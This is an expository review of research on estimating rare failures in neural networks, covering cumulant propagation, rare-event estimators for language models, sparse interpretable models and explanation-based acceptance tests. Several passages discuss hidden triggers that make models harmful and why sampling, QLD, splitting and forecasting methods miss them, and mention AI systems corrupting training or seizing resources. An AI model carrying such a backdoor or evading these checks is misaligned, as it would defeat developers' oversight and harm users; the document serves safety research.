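ARC's main result about averages over networks concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest common type of neural network. Each layer of an MLP multiplies a list of n numbers by a grid of weights, where n is the network's width, then applies an activation function to each result. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that reads the weights of one network and estimates its average output on normally distributed inputs. The paper draws the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The randomness of the weights matters only for the score, which is the squared error averaged over many such networks.

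The algorithm, called *cumulant propagation*, never runs the network. It tracks how the numbers in each layer vary as the input varies, using summary statistics called *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The algorithm has four steps:

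1. Choose a maximum order K, and start from the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. At each multiplication by weights, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones. This adds no error, because every new number is a weighted sum of old ones.
3. At each activation function, replace the function with the first few terms of a series of polynomials, and use these to approximate the new cumulants up to order K.
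4. At the last layer, return the first-order cumulants.

In the first layer of a ReLU network, for example, each unit's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance about 2. After ReLU, the unit's output has a mean of about 0.56. The mean input to a unit in the next layer is therefore about 0.56 times the sum of its incoming weights, which the algorithm reads from the network.

Dropping the later terms of the series adds little error when the network is wide, because the covariance between two different units is typically only about 1/√n, and its higher powers are smaller still. A unit's variance does not shrink with width, so Wu and colleagues handle repeated appearances of the same unit separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

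With K = 2, the average squared error is on the order of 1/n². Ignoring constant factors, sampling needs n² runs to match that, while the algorithm takes about as much computation as n runs. At a width of 256, sampling needs 65,536 runs and the algorithm takes the equivalent of 256. Wu and colleagues prove that for any fixed depth, their best version reaches an average squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and an ε² no larger than about 1/n².

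They tested the algorithm on ReLU networks of width 256, using the average of about 17 billion runs as the true value. With two hidden layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error for the same amount of arithmetic. With four, their squared error was 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling's, and with eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on minor operations that hardly affect the count.

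The results for rare events matter most to ARC. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. They let the algorithm use about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that many runs is worse than guessing zero for any probability below about 1.8 in 10,000. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million. It beat every alternative they tried until the probability fell to around two in 100 million.

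### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC opened the problem to outsiders through the White-Box Estimation Challenge, run with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests. Contestants submitted programs that read the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate the average value of each unit in its last layer, within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. The rules allowed any method, including sampling, though the organisers expected that the best possible algorithms would not use it.

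So far, the contest has mainly shown how much the best method depends on network depth. In a warm-up round on networks with 8 hidden layers, the leading entries appeared to be variants of ARC's third-order method with learned corrections. Phase 1 kept the width at 256 but raised the depth to 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling.

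*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of the published write-ups, collects measurements that help explain the change. One team found that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32 layers, where the method was also unstable. Errors in the estimated averages pass from layer to layer almost undiminished, so they accumulate. Analysing the weights still helped when contestants combined it with sampling. The same team calculated the averages at layer 6 from the weights, used them to correct a sampler, and cut its error on new networks by a factor of about 2.4. The survey covers only contestants who published their methods. One of them counted 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

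Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for a network with L hidden layers of width n, the squared error relative to the output's variance is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. In Phase 1, L/n was 1/8. For Phase 2 the organisers chose networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. This lowers L/n to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer experiments at width 256. With K = 3, the conjectured bound is 512 times smaller than in Phase 1. AIcrowd still expected depth to be a challenge at 16 layers. It is an open question, even for random networks, whether any method that reads the weights can match sampling as depth grows without limit.

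### Selected networks

A low average error over random weights gives little assurance about the trained networks that developers deploy. An estimator of failure probabilities could have a root-mean-square error of one in a million over random networks and still return 0 for some networks that always fail, as long as these make up no more than 2⁻⁴⁰ of all random networks, or about one in a trillion.

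Now suppose that a developer draws 2⁴⁰ random networks and keeps the one with the best score. If a fraction 2⁻⁴⁰ of all networks are faulty, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the candidates is faulty. If faulty networks tend to score well, for example because a low estimate of failure raises the score, the developer will probably pick one. Choosing among fewer candidates is much less dangerous, because choosing among N makes any given kind of network at most N times as likely. A developer who chose among a thousand would end up with a faulty network at most about once in a billion times.

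Training selects much more strongly than that. If random weights produced random labels, finding a network that assigns the correct one of ten labels to each of 1,000 pictures would take about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ random draws, or 2³³²². For the same argument to cover a network selected this strongly, the faulty share would have to be well below 2⁻³³²². The theorem on random MLPs limits only the average squared error, and the algorithm's running time grows in proportion to 1/ε², so it cannot feasibly show that the faulty share is that small. The true share may be far smaller than the theorem guarantees, but nobody has shown that it is small enough.

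Cumulant propagation may also be inaccurate for trained networks. It ignores high-order cumulants because they are small in random networks, but training can make them large. For example, suppose a network contains five signals, each +1 or −1, where four are independent coin flips and the fifth is their product. Any four of the five are independent of each other, so an estimator that tracks dependence among at most four signals at a time treats all five as independent coin flips. It would estimate a 50% chance that the product of all five is −1, when the product is always +1. If training had given the fifth signal the opposite sign, the product would always be −1, and the estimate would still be 50%.

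The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that particular high-order cumulants can matter much more in trained networks. ARC suspects that an explanation could identify which of them to track, and that each training step could update the explanation. It compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and each training step as the inductive step. So far it has the base case for wide networks of fixed depth. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a larger random one by lowering their estimate of the difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because their guarantees cover only random networks.

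### Compression as a bridge

*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also sketches a more general way to get from random networks to structured ones, which is to compress the structured network until it looks typical. It calls a program *efficiently compressible* if a significantly shorter program can rebuild it, in time proportional to its length, and then run it. ARC's plan is to find an average-case estimator that needs no explanation and works for every program that is not efficiently compressible. ARC would then handle a structured program by using its compressed form as the explanation, checking that this rebuilds the original, and applying the estimator to the compressed form.

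For example, suppose the second million weights of a network are a copy of the first million. An estimator designed for random weights would treat the two halves as independent and could be badly wrong. The compressed form consists of one million weights and an instruction to copy them. If those weights have no further pattern, they look like a random draw. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes this as turning worst-case problems into average-case ones. A network that is very unusual among all networks may be quite ordinary among those whose second half copies the first.

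The average-case estimator would have to work for programs in general, which is much more than ARC has achieved for MLPs. ARC says that success with random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step and can in principle run any program, would be a major step forward. There is also no known feasible way to confirm that a compressed form of the network has no structure left in it, though the estimator can confirm that it rebuilds the network. Someone could therefore supply a version that compresses away the harmless regularities but leaves the dangerous one in place, and the estimator would treat what was left as random.

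The plan depends on a hope that ARC summarises as "structure implies efficient compression". Without "efficient", this is easy to prove. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, however long the program takes to run. Suppose a network's weights take up m bits, and the average-case estimator fails on a 2⁻⁴⁰ fraction of all possible weights. An ordered list of the failures has 2^(m−40) entries, so a failing network's position in the list takes only m − 40 bits. That position and a fixed-length program that generates the list together describe the network completely. The rarer the failures are, the more bits this saves.

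Decoding such a description is infeasible, though, because the program has to compare the estimate with the true average for each of the 2ᵐ possible settings of the weights. Even 1,000 bits of weights have about 10³⁰¹ settings. The most extreme of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ random functions, the earlier example of an explanation that nobody can check, has an even shorter description, but following it means trying every setting and keeping the most extreme, which takes just as long.

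So the plan needs compressed forms that are quick to decode, which brings it very close to the no-coincidence conjecture. The verifier described earlier accepts a circuit when given a fast program that prints it and is at least ten bits shorter. It already rejects at least 99% of random circuits, so if it also accepted every circuit with property P, the conjecture would be true. If the conjecture is false, then for any polynomial time limit, infinitely many circuits with P have no such compressed form. ARC does not spell out this inference, but it follows from the definitions. A false conjecture would rule out the bridge as a general method for circuits, though trained networks might still all be compressible.

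The bridge could also fail if the conjecture is true. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says in a footnote that it doesn't think the compression approach works quite as stated, because of one-way functions. Suppose a network applies a one-way function to its own weights and then runs the output as its program. The output could be highly structured, say with its second half all zeros, while the weights themselves look random. The explanation is simple, since anyone can apply the function and inspect the output. But rebuilding the weights from a short description of the output would mean reversing the function. In such cases, ARC suggests compressing the output instead of the weights.

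Then someone has to find the compressed form. *Competing with sampling* leaves open whether a process running alongside training would have enough time to find it. *A Mike's-Eye View* suggests the explanation might be a series of programs, from a short one that takes a very long time to rebuild the network to longer ones that rebuild it faster.

### Averages over inputs

For a single trained network, a developer can avoid the selection problem by returning to sampling, which is valid whatever the weights are. Several methods add an assumption to extrapolate from a sample to rarer events, and none of them needs a full explanation of the network. Disproving the conjecture would not change how well these methods work.

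Wu and Hilton compared such methods on language models that always output the token (a word or piece of a word) with the highest score. They used each method to estimate how often a model would output a particular token on each of eight kinds of text, including English, Spanish and hexadecimal characters. Two of the methods used importance sampling, with a search for inputs that make the token more likely. The other two extrapolated from the network's internal activity. One of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), is the method described earlier that splits internal states into two parts and recombines them.

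Wu and Hilton scored the methods with a loss that is 0 for a perfect estimate and higher for underestimates than for equally large overestimates. The loss is about 2.4 for an estimate five times too low and about 0.8 for one five times too high. On two of their models, the importance-sampling methods had average losses between 2.2 and 3.3. QLD had losses of 3.8 and 4.9, and the other extrapolation method had losses of 5.8 and 6.1, not much better than the 6.5 and 6.9 from giving every token the same estimate. No method was best in every case, and on one of these models QLD did better than one of the importance-sampling methods on the kind of text labelled "colon".

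Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that these scores make all the methods look somewhat better than they are. The measure is infinite when an estimate is exactly 0, which happens when importance sampling finds no input that produces the token. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer who needed the estimates would not have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that stays finite at 0 and lets the user set how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

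They also propose a new estimator, which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It starts with a population of internal states and scores each by how close the network is to outputting the target token. It discards the lowest-scoring states, replaces them with altered copies of the others, and repeats this with a higher threshold until the surviving states produce the token. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each round. If half the states survive each time, 30 rounds reach a probability of about one in a billion. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat the strongest existing one on models with one and four layers, and roughly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD could do better because it tends to estimate too high, which may be an advantage when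 looking for catastrophic failures.

Jones and colleagues instead use a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the query produces a given behaviour. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. Suppose that the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a one in a million chance of producing dangerous instructions, the riskiest of 10,000 has one in 100,000, and the riskiest of 100,000 has one in 10,000. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10 million would have about a 1% chance. This method doesn't require anyone to observe the behaviour, and their forecasts held up for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions.

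Each method puts an assumption where ARC would put an explanation, and a hidden failure can violate every one of them.

| Method | Assumption | Effect of a hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Wu and Hilton) | A search can find inputs that cause the failure | If near misses look no different from harmless inputs, the search finds nothing and the estimate is 0 |
| QLD (Wu and Hilton) | The two parts of an internal state are independent | If the trigger causes activity that never occurs in the sample, recombining the sample cannot produce it |
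| Multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | A distribution fitted to sampled internal states also describes the rare ones | The fitted distribution can give the triggered state almost no probability |
| Forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | The riskiest queries continue the trend in the test sample | The risk jumps from almost nothing to near certainty, with no trend beforehand |

Suppose a trigger occurs in one input in a million and always causes a catastrophe. A sample of about 65,000 inputs, the number of runs that Wu and Hilton allowed each method, will miss it 94% of the time. QLD can turn that sample into more than four billion synthetic states, but if the trigger switches on a part of the network that was inactive throughout the sample, that part will be inactive in all of them. The model would then get the same estimate as an otherwise identical model without the trigger. These methods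 work best on failures that arise by accident from ordinary behaviour, where their assumptions are reasonable.

### When average performance is enough

In some settings, good average behaviour is enough. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if no small set of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Developers then don't have to anticipate rare inputs. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining on the new inputs corrects it before it does much damage.

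Christiano makes this precise. An AI system makes T decisions, one after another. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, assuming the system behaves as intended from then on, and let k be the number of decisions before what developers learn from one can affect the system. The goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that always behaves as intended, to be at most a constant times

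ρ · k · √T.

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks over time. If developers retrain after every decision (k = 1), the bound after 10,000 decisions is around 100ρ, which is 1% of the loss from getting every decision as wrong as possible. After a million decisions, that share falls to 0.1%.

This bound depends on two assumptions. The first is that developers can measure how good each decision was, which is difficult if the consequences take years to appear. The second is that training adapts as fast as theory predicts for simpler (convex) learning problems, which nobody has proved for neural networks. Christiano considers the second assumption reasonable and says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with it. He also warns that low stakes do not make a system safe if people cannot understand what it is doing. A situation can deteriorate through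 thousands of small steps, none of which looks alarming.

The bound is useful only if ρ and k are small compared with everything at stake. Christiano therefore requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people. Either would prevent the retraining on which the argument relies, as would a failure that does all its damage at once. If someone published the factors of RSA-2048 and every copy of a model triggered by them turned harmful on the same day, the developers might not get a chance to retrain it.

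## Restricting architecture or training so that explanations exist

Retraining cannot undo a failure that does all its damage in one day, so a developer may still want a guarantee about the particular network it uses. Even if the no-coincidence conjecture is false, such a guarantee may be possible for some networks. A developer could choose an architecture in which every network has an explanation, record training so that explanations are easier to build, or refuse to deploy any network that lacks an explanation.

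### Classes with nothing unexplained

ARC's result about triangles gives a class in which every outrageous coincidence has an explanation. The earlier example had three groups of 10,000 points, with a 1/100 chance of a link between any two points from different groups. Such a random graph has about 3 million links and a million triangles. More generally, ARC considered three groups of n points with a link probability of about 1/√n. It proved that any graph with noticeably more than n^1.75 triangles (10 million in the example) has an explanation that a verifier can check in time proportional to the number of links. The time limit matters because a slower verifier could count the triangles.

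ARC leaves the proof to the reader. One that works uses this verifier:

1. The explanation gives a number to every point in the first two groups, scaled so that the squares of the numbers in each group add up to 1.
2. For each pair of points, one from each of these groups, the verifier multiplies the two numbers. It multiplies the result by 0.99 if a link joins the points and by −0.01 if not, and adds everything up to get a score.
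3. The verifier accepts if the score is above 25.

The verifier can avoid visiting all 100 million pairs by adding up the products for linked pairs and subtracting 0.01 times the product of the two groups' totals.

In a random graph, no choice of numbers scores much above 20. But if a graph has 30 million triangles and typical counts of links and two-link paths, some choice of numbers must score at least 29. This follows from a standard matrix inequality, which limits the triangles in such a graph to about 1 million plus 1 million times its highest possible score. For example, if 300 points in each group are all linked to one another, they form 27 million triangles, and numbers that single out those points score about 297. The verifier can count links and two-link paths directly, and it accepts any graph in which those counts are far from typical.

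Vaintrob and Bhatt also extended the result to permanents. To compute the permanent of a square grid of numbers, one considers every way of choosing one number from each row and column, multiplies the numbers in each choice, and adds up the products. Computing a permanent exactly is at least as hard as any problem in NP, yet ARC found this setting too simple as well. For triangles, only one kind of structure can produce a large excess, and a standard algorithm can find the high-scoring numbers without any help. Circuits can have property P for many more reasons.

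Some useful programs are just as limited. In a decision tree that reads random bits, a leaf at depth d receives a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of the inputs. Adding these fractions for the harmful leaves gives the exact failure rate. A tree with 1,000 leaves needs at most 1,000 additions. A developer who used only such trees would not need the no-coincidence conjecture. But nobody knows how to build a capable language model out of small decision trees.

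### Networks that can imitate any circuit

Most neural networks are powerful enough to imitate circuits. Eight ReLU units can reproduce any of the three-bit gates in ARC's reversible circuits, with one unit for each of the eight possible settings of the three bits. For example, the unit for the setting 1, 0, 1 computes

ReLU(x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ − 2),

which is 1 for that setting and 0 for the other seven. Each output bit of the gate is the sum of four of the eight units. At n = 20, a circuit with 400 layers of 20 gates becomes a network with 64,000 units in layers of 160. One more unit can return 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise.

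Suppose an architecture has room for these units, and some fast verifier accepts a short explanation for every network of that architecture that never fails. To check a circuit for property P, anyone could translate it into a network and run the verifier. If the conjecture is false, then at some circuit size this method must accept bogus explanations for more than 1% of random circuits. This applies the Alignment Research Center's observation about universal Turing machines in reverse. If an architecture can imitate every circuit, every failure of the conjecture also applies to that architecture.

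Making the network sparse, so that most of its weights are zero, does not avoid this. Each unit in the imitation takes input from at most 12 units in the previous layer, however large the circuit is. For circuits with n = 1,500, only about one weight in 1,000 would be nonzero.

Making the network shallow does not avoid the problem either, at least if we want a guarantee that the network never fails. A network with one hidden layer can take as input a transcript of a circuit's run, listing the value of every wire after every layer. Each hidden unit checks one condition, such as whether a particular gate gave the right bit for a particular setting, and returns 1 if the transcript violates it. The network fails, by outputting 1, only if there are no violations and the run ends in a hit. At n = 20 this takes about 192,000 hidden units. The circuit has property P exactly when the network never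 outputs 1, so a verifier for such networks would also be a verifier for circuits. This construction matters much less for estimates of how often a network fails, because almost every random transcript is wrong, which makes the failure rate practically zero whether or not the circuit has P.

A restriction can therefore either give up a great deal of computing power or cover only the weights that people actually choose or training reaches. ARC has looked for a restriction between these two. *Competing with sampling* considers networks with one very wide hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and whose output weights can be anything. Because the first layer is random, nobody can choose its weights to build gates. ARC approximates the network by a polynomial in its inputs and puts the polynomial's coefficients into the explanation, which has room for them if the hidden layer is wide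 enough. By late 2025 ARC had worked out how to supply the coefficients but not how to turn them into an estimate efficiently in every case. The guarantee would hold for every choice of output weights, but only on average over the random first layer.

### Training networks to be readable

The largest effort to make training favour explainable networks comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest values in each weight matrix to zero, and they kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

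The researchers then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they froze parts of the model at their average values and searched for the smallest remaining part that could still do the task. These parts had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the corresponding parts of ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well. The part that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another records whether it is single or double, and a later component copies that record to the end of the string.

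A second example comes closer to what ARC wants, because researchers used an explanation to predict a failure before anyone had seen it. One model measures nesting depth by averaging a bracket signal over all the text so far, and uses this to decide how many brackets close a list. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

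*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have individual explanations, which is not true of the dense models in the comparison.

The results do not show that sparse training produces only networks that have explanations. Gao and colleagues looked for the part of a model that performs a task on ordinary examples, and a hidden trigger could be in the parts they froze. Even for the bracket task, they doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task beforehand. They also warn that more capable models may perform complex tasks "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description". If that is right, the restriction would stop working for more capable models, where developers would need it most.

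Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. On the same hardware, a training run that takes one week for a dense model would take about 2 to 19 years for a sparse one. Better programming could recover some of this but not all, because modern chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits that do this can perform about 989 trillion operations per second. Scattered nonzero weights mostly have to use the rest of the chip, which can perform about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues conclude that such networks are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. They have not managed to keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas the largest models have trillions of weights.

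To get around this, they also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states at each layer. They changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, which made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark. They suggest using this method only for important behaviour such as deception. A sparse stand-in might make the dense model's explanation easier to find, but differences between the two models could hide a failure.

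### What a proof costs

Researchers have also measured how much computation a full guarantee takes for a trained network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an understanding of how a network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method in terms close to ARC's, as a verifier that reads the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound.

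Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny networks to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one attention head, a component that sets how much to take from each position in the input. In every network the head gave larger numbers more weight, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copied whatever it attended to. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

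| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers, and deduce the rest | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also replace parts of the calculation with a simpler description | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding the network cut the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million, but the guarantee became much weaker. The 95.3% bound on accuracy allows an error rate of 4.7%, nearly 60 times the true rate, so it could not rule out a failure that occurs once in a million inputs. These networks are also far smaller than a language model.

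The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Any description of a network leaves out small, patternless remainders. A proof must hold however these combine, so it has to allow for the worst case. For example, if 100 remainders can each shift a result by 0.01 in either direction, the worst case is a shift of 1. If their signs were random and independent, the shift would typically be about 0.1. ARC's estimators would use the smaller figure by default and change it only if an explanation showed that the remainders were related. They would therefore need less computation than proofs and give tighter results, but they could be wrong.

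### Explaining a network while training it

A developer who keeps an ordinary architecture might still get explanations by building them during training. *Competing with sampling* calls this the "train and explain" form of the matching sampling principle. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The seed stands for all the random choices in training, including the choice of examples. The principle is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every T there is an explaining algorithm E, which turns the same seed into an explanation E(s), such that for every ε > 0:

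- E runs in at most a fixed multiple of the time that T takes.
- G is mechanistic and keeps to the same time limit as in the basic principle.
- E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x(M_{T(s)}(c, x))].

The inequality is the same except that both sides now also average over training runs. If T has unlimited time, T can pick the worst possible weights and E the best possible explanation, so the statement reduces to the basic principle. If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the total time doubles, which ARC calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe".

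The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that E can keep up with T because E never has to reverse anything. If T obfuscates the weights at the end, E has already seen the original weights. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives a further argument. If an explanation has no more parameters than the network, searching for it at random takes no longer than searching for the network at random. If training instead makes small changes to the network, each should require a change to the explanation of similar size or smaller.

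ARC itself points out a flaw in this argument, which is that explanations can be longer than the thing they explain. Its example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but an explanation of why certain patterns tend to appear together might involve a particular arrangement of 250 cells. ARC replies that such an arrangement affects the averages only if it often arises by chance, so a search that takes no more computation than running the simulation should find it. ARC considers this plausible but has no proof.

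Christiano writes in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He says it would be "a huge milestone" to explain those in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks that perform simple algorithms. One of them has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers.

### Whether a short digest can replace the record

E's output must be about as short as the weights, while a full record of training may be far longer. Neyman has asked whether a short digest of the record would always be enough. Aaronson states the question without reference to neural networks. Let f be a fast function that turns a long string x, representing the training data and random choices, into a short string f(x) of n bits, representing the trained network. Some properties of f(x) may be easy to calculate from x but infeasible to calculate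 from f(x) alone. He asks whether a fast algorithm can always produce a digest of x, no longer than a fixed multiple of n, from which these properties are still easy to calculate.

Aaronson's possible counterexample uses the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. Let N be a product of two large primes p and q, and fix a number b. The record x is a very long whole number, and the "trained network" is the remainder when bˣ is divided by N. The property to calculate is the remainder of cˣ for some other number c. If c is itself a power of b, then bˣ determines this remainder, but there is no known feasible way to get it from bˣ alone. (Aaronson takes b to be a generator of all the numbers in question. No such b exists when p and q are both odd, but limiting c to powers of b repairs the example.)

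Anyone who has x can calculate cˣ quickly by repeated squaring. A short digest also exists, namely the remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if N = 77, then p = 7, q = 11 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60. If x = 1,000,003, the digest is 43, and c⁴³ and c^1,000,003 leave the same remainder when divided by 77, for every c that shares no factor with 77. With N = RSA-2048 and a record of a million bits, the digest would be at most 2,048 bits long.

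Computing this digest, however, requires knowing p and q, because subtracting the digest from x gives a multiple of (p − 1)(q − 1), which is enough to factor N. Aaronson knows of no other short digest that would work. So someone who watched all of training might still be unable to write a short summary of it, even though one exists. The example does not rule out digests for someone with a quantum computer, who could factor N.

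If Aaronson is right, E may have to leave out something that the full record contains. But the example does not refute the train-and-explain principle, which is about averages and compares the estimator with sampling. To express cˣ as an average, a network could guess at random which power of b gives c, and return a bit of the answer if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. Nearly every guess would be wrong, so the average would be almost exactly 0, and an estimator that always returned 0 would do better than any feasible amount of sampling. The missing information could still matter to a developer who needs to know about failures far too rare to sample.

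The no-coincidence conjecture allows explanations of any polynomial length, so the full training record would qualify without a digest. A verifier could rerun training to confirm that the record produces exactly these weights, which would rule out later tampering. But knowing where the weights came from doesn't establish whether they ever cause a catastrophe.

Recording training therefore helps most when a reason for the network's safety exists but is hard to see in the finished weights. This includes cases where the conjecture is false only because of its wording, or only for circuits that no feasible process produces. It may also include the case where the conjecture is false for typical random circuits, because training does not draw circuits at random. If the conjecture is false for trained networks, the record helps little. E can output claims it can't prove, but they still need some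 basis. Training uses a limited number of examples, and at n = 100 neither T nor E could check all 2²⁰⁰ relevant inputs. If a network is safe for no reason that anyone could write down, its training would not show that it is safe.

### Explanations as an acceptance test

A developer could also leave architecture and training alone and deploy only networks that come with a certificate. This test needs only enough safe networks to have explanations, whereas a general estimator needs all of them to. If the conjecture is false, the developer will reject some safe networks because they have no certificate, but that does not make deployment more dangerous. ARC made a related point about its own plan in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, arguing that methods for finding explanations would be valuable even if they did not work for arbitrary models.

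The test works only if the verifier rejects bogus explanations, and this matters more as the test rejects more safe networks. Suppose one candidate network in 100 hides a failure, and the verifier accepts a bogus explanation for one in 100 of the networks that do.

| Safe networks that have a certificate | Candidates trained per network accepted | Accepted networks that hide a failure |
|---|---|---|
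| 50% | 2 | 0.02% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 920 | 9% |

If only 1% of safe networks have certificates, the test requires 100 training runs and provides no benefit. If only 0.1% do, an accepted network is nine times as likely to have a hidden failure as one chosen without any test. The verifier is useful only if it accepts safe networks more often than unsafe ones, so when few safe networks have certificates, an even smaller share of unsafe networks can have bogus ones.

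Training networks to pass the test would waste fewer runs. But it would also reward networks that passed on bogus explanations, and the 1% limit on the verifier's errors applies only to random circuits. Accepting only formal proofs would remove this danger, but far fewer networks would pass. With the 34-million-operation proof that Gross and colleagues used, a rule requiring proof of 99% accuracy would typically reject networks that were right 99.92% of the time.

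How much we would lose by applying the test depends on how the conjecture fails. If it is false only in its wording or only for circuits that training cannot reach, nearly every trained network should have an explanation, and the main difficulty is finding it. If it is false for trained networks, the losses could be large and might fall on the most capable systems. Work on sparse models supports this concern. Gao and colleagues found that making a model of a given size sparser made it easier to understand but worse at its job. They also suggest that networks may gain a fundamental advantage from spreading some concepts across several shared units, which makes them harder to interpret.

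The developer would bear the burden first, through extra training runs, delays and perhaps a weaker product. Everyone, including rivals who skipped the test, would benefit from the lower risk of catastrophe, so each developer would have a reason to let others go first. A law or agreement binding all developers would remove the advantage of waiting and shift much of the burden to users, whose AI would be more expensive or less capable.

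The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not count on developers making large sacrifices. Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training. In a footnote to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC accepts that, for economic reasons, developers would probably use its explained model to align an ordinary network and then deploy the ordinary network. An acceptance test fits this plan only if the ordinary network has to pass it too. If no sufficiently capable network could pass, the test would amount to a ban on them, and companies and governments that wanted one would have a strong incentive to weaken the test.

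## Giving up worst-case guarantees against hidden failures

A developer who cannot get explanations for capable networks but insists on using them has to accept a weaker guarantee. The strongest guarantee covers every network of a given architecture, including one built to defeat the method for finding failures. A narrower guarantee covers every network that a given training process can produce. The narrowest covers only the distribution of inputs that the developer tested.

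What a false conjecture removes depends on how it is false:

| How the conjecture is false | Every network | Every network that training can produce | Inputs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| In wording | Still possible | Still possible | Unaffected |
| Out of reach | Ruled out | Still possible | Unaffected |
| For typical circuits | Ruled out | Open | Unaffected |
| For trained networks | Ruled out | Ruled out | Unaffected |

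"Still possible" means only that the guarantee would not be ruled out if the conjecture were false. "Ruled out" applies to fast estimators that rely on short written explanations, and to architectures that can imitate any circuit, which most architectures can. Sampling keeps its guarantee in every case, but that guarantee never covered triggers missing from the tests.

Losing the guarantee for every network would matter less to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) than it seems, because ARC already plans to watch training instead of analysing finished weights. That plan needs a guarantee for the networks that training produces, and a false conjecture clearly rules this out only if it is false for trained networks. Even then, ARC's train-and-explain principle could hold if a few training runs ended in unexplained networks, because it requires accuracy on average over runs. A developer using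 explanations as an acceptance test could discard those runs and train again.

### ARC's reaction and Christiano's odds

The Alignment Research Center has acknowledged that a disproof might make it change research direction, though it did not name a new one. It based its belief that networks are explainable on a more general belief that all surprising mathematical structure has an explanation. A disproof would therefore remove its main stated reason for thinking networks are explainable, but would not show that they aren't.

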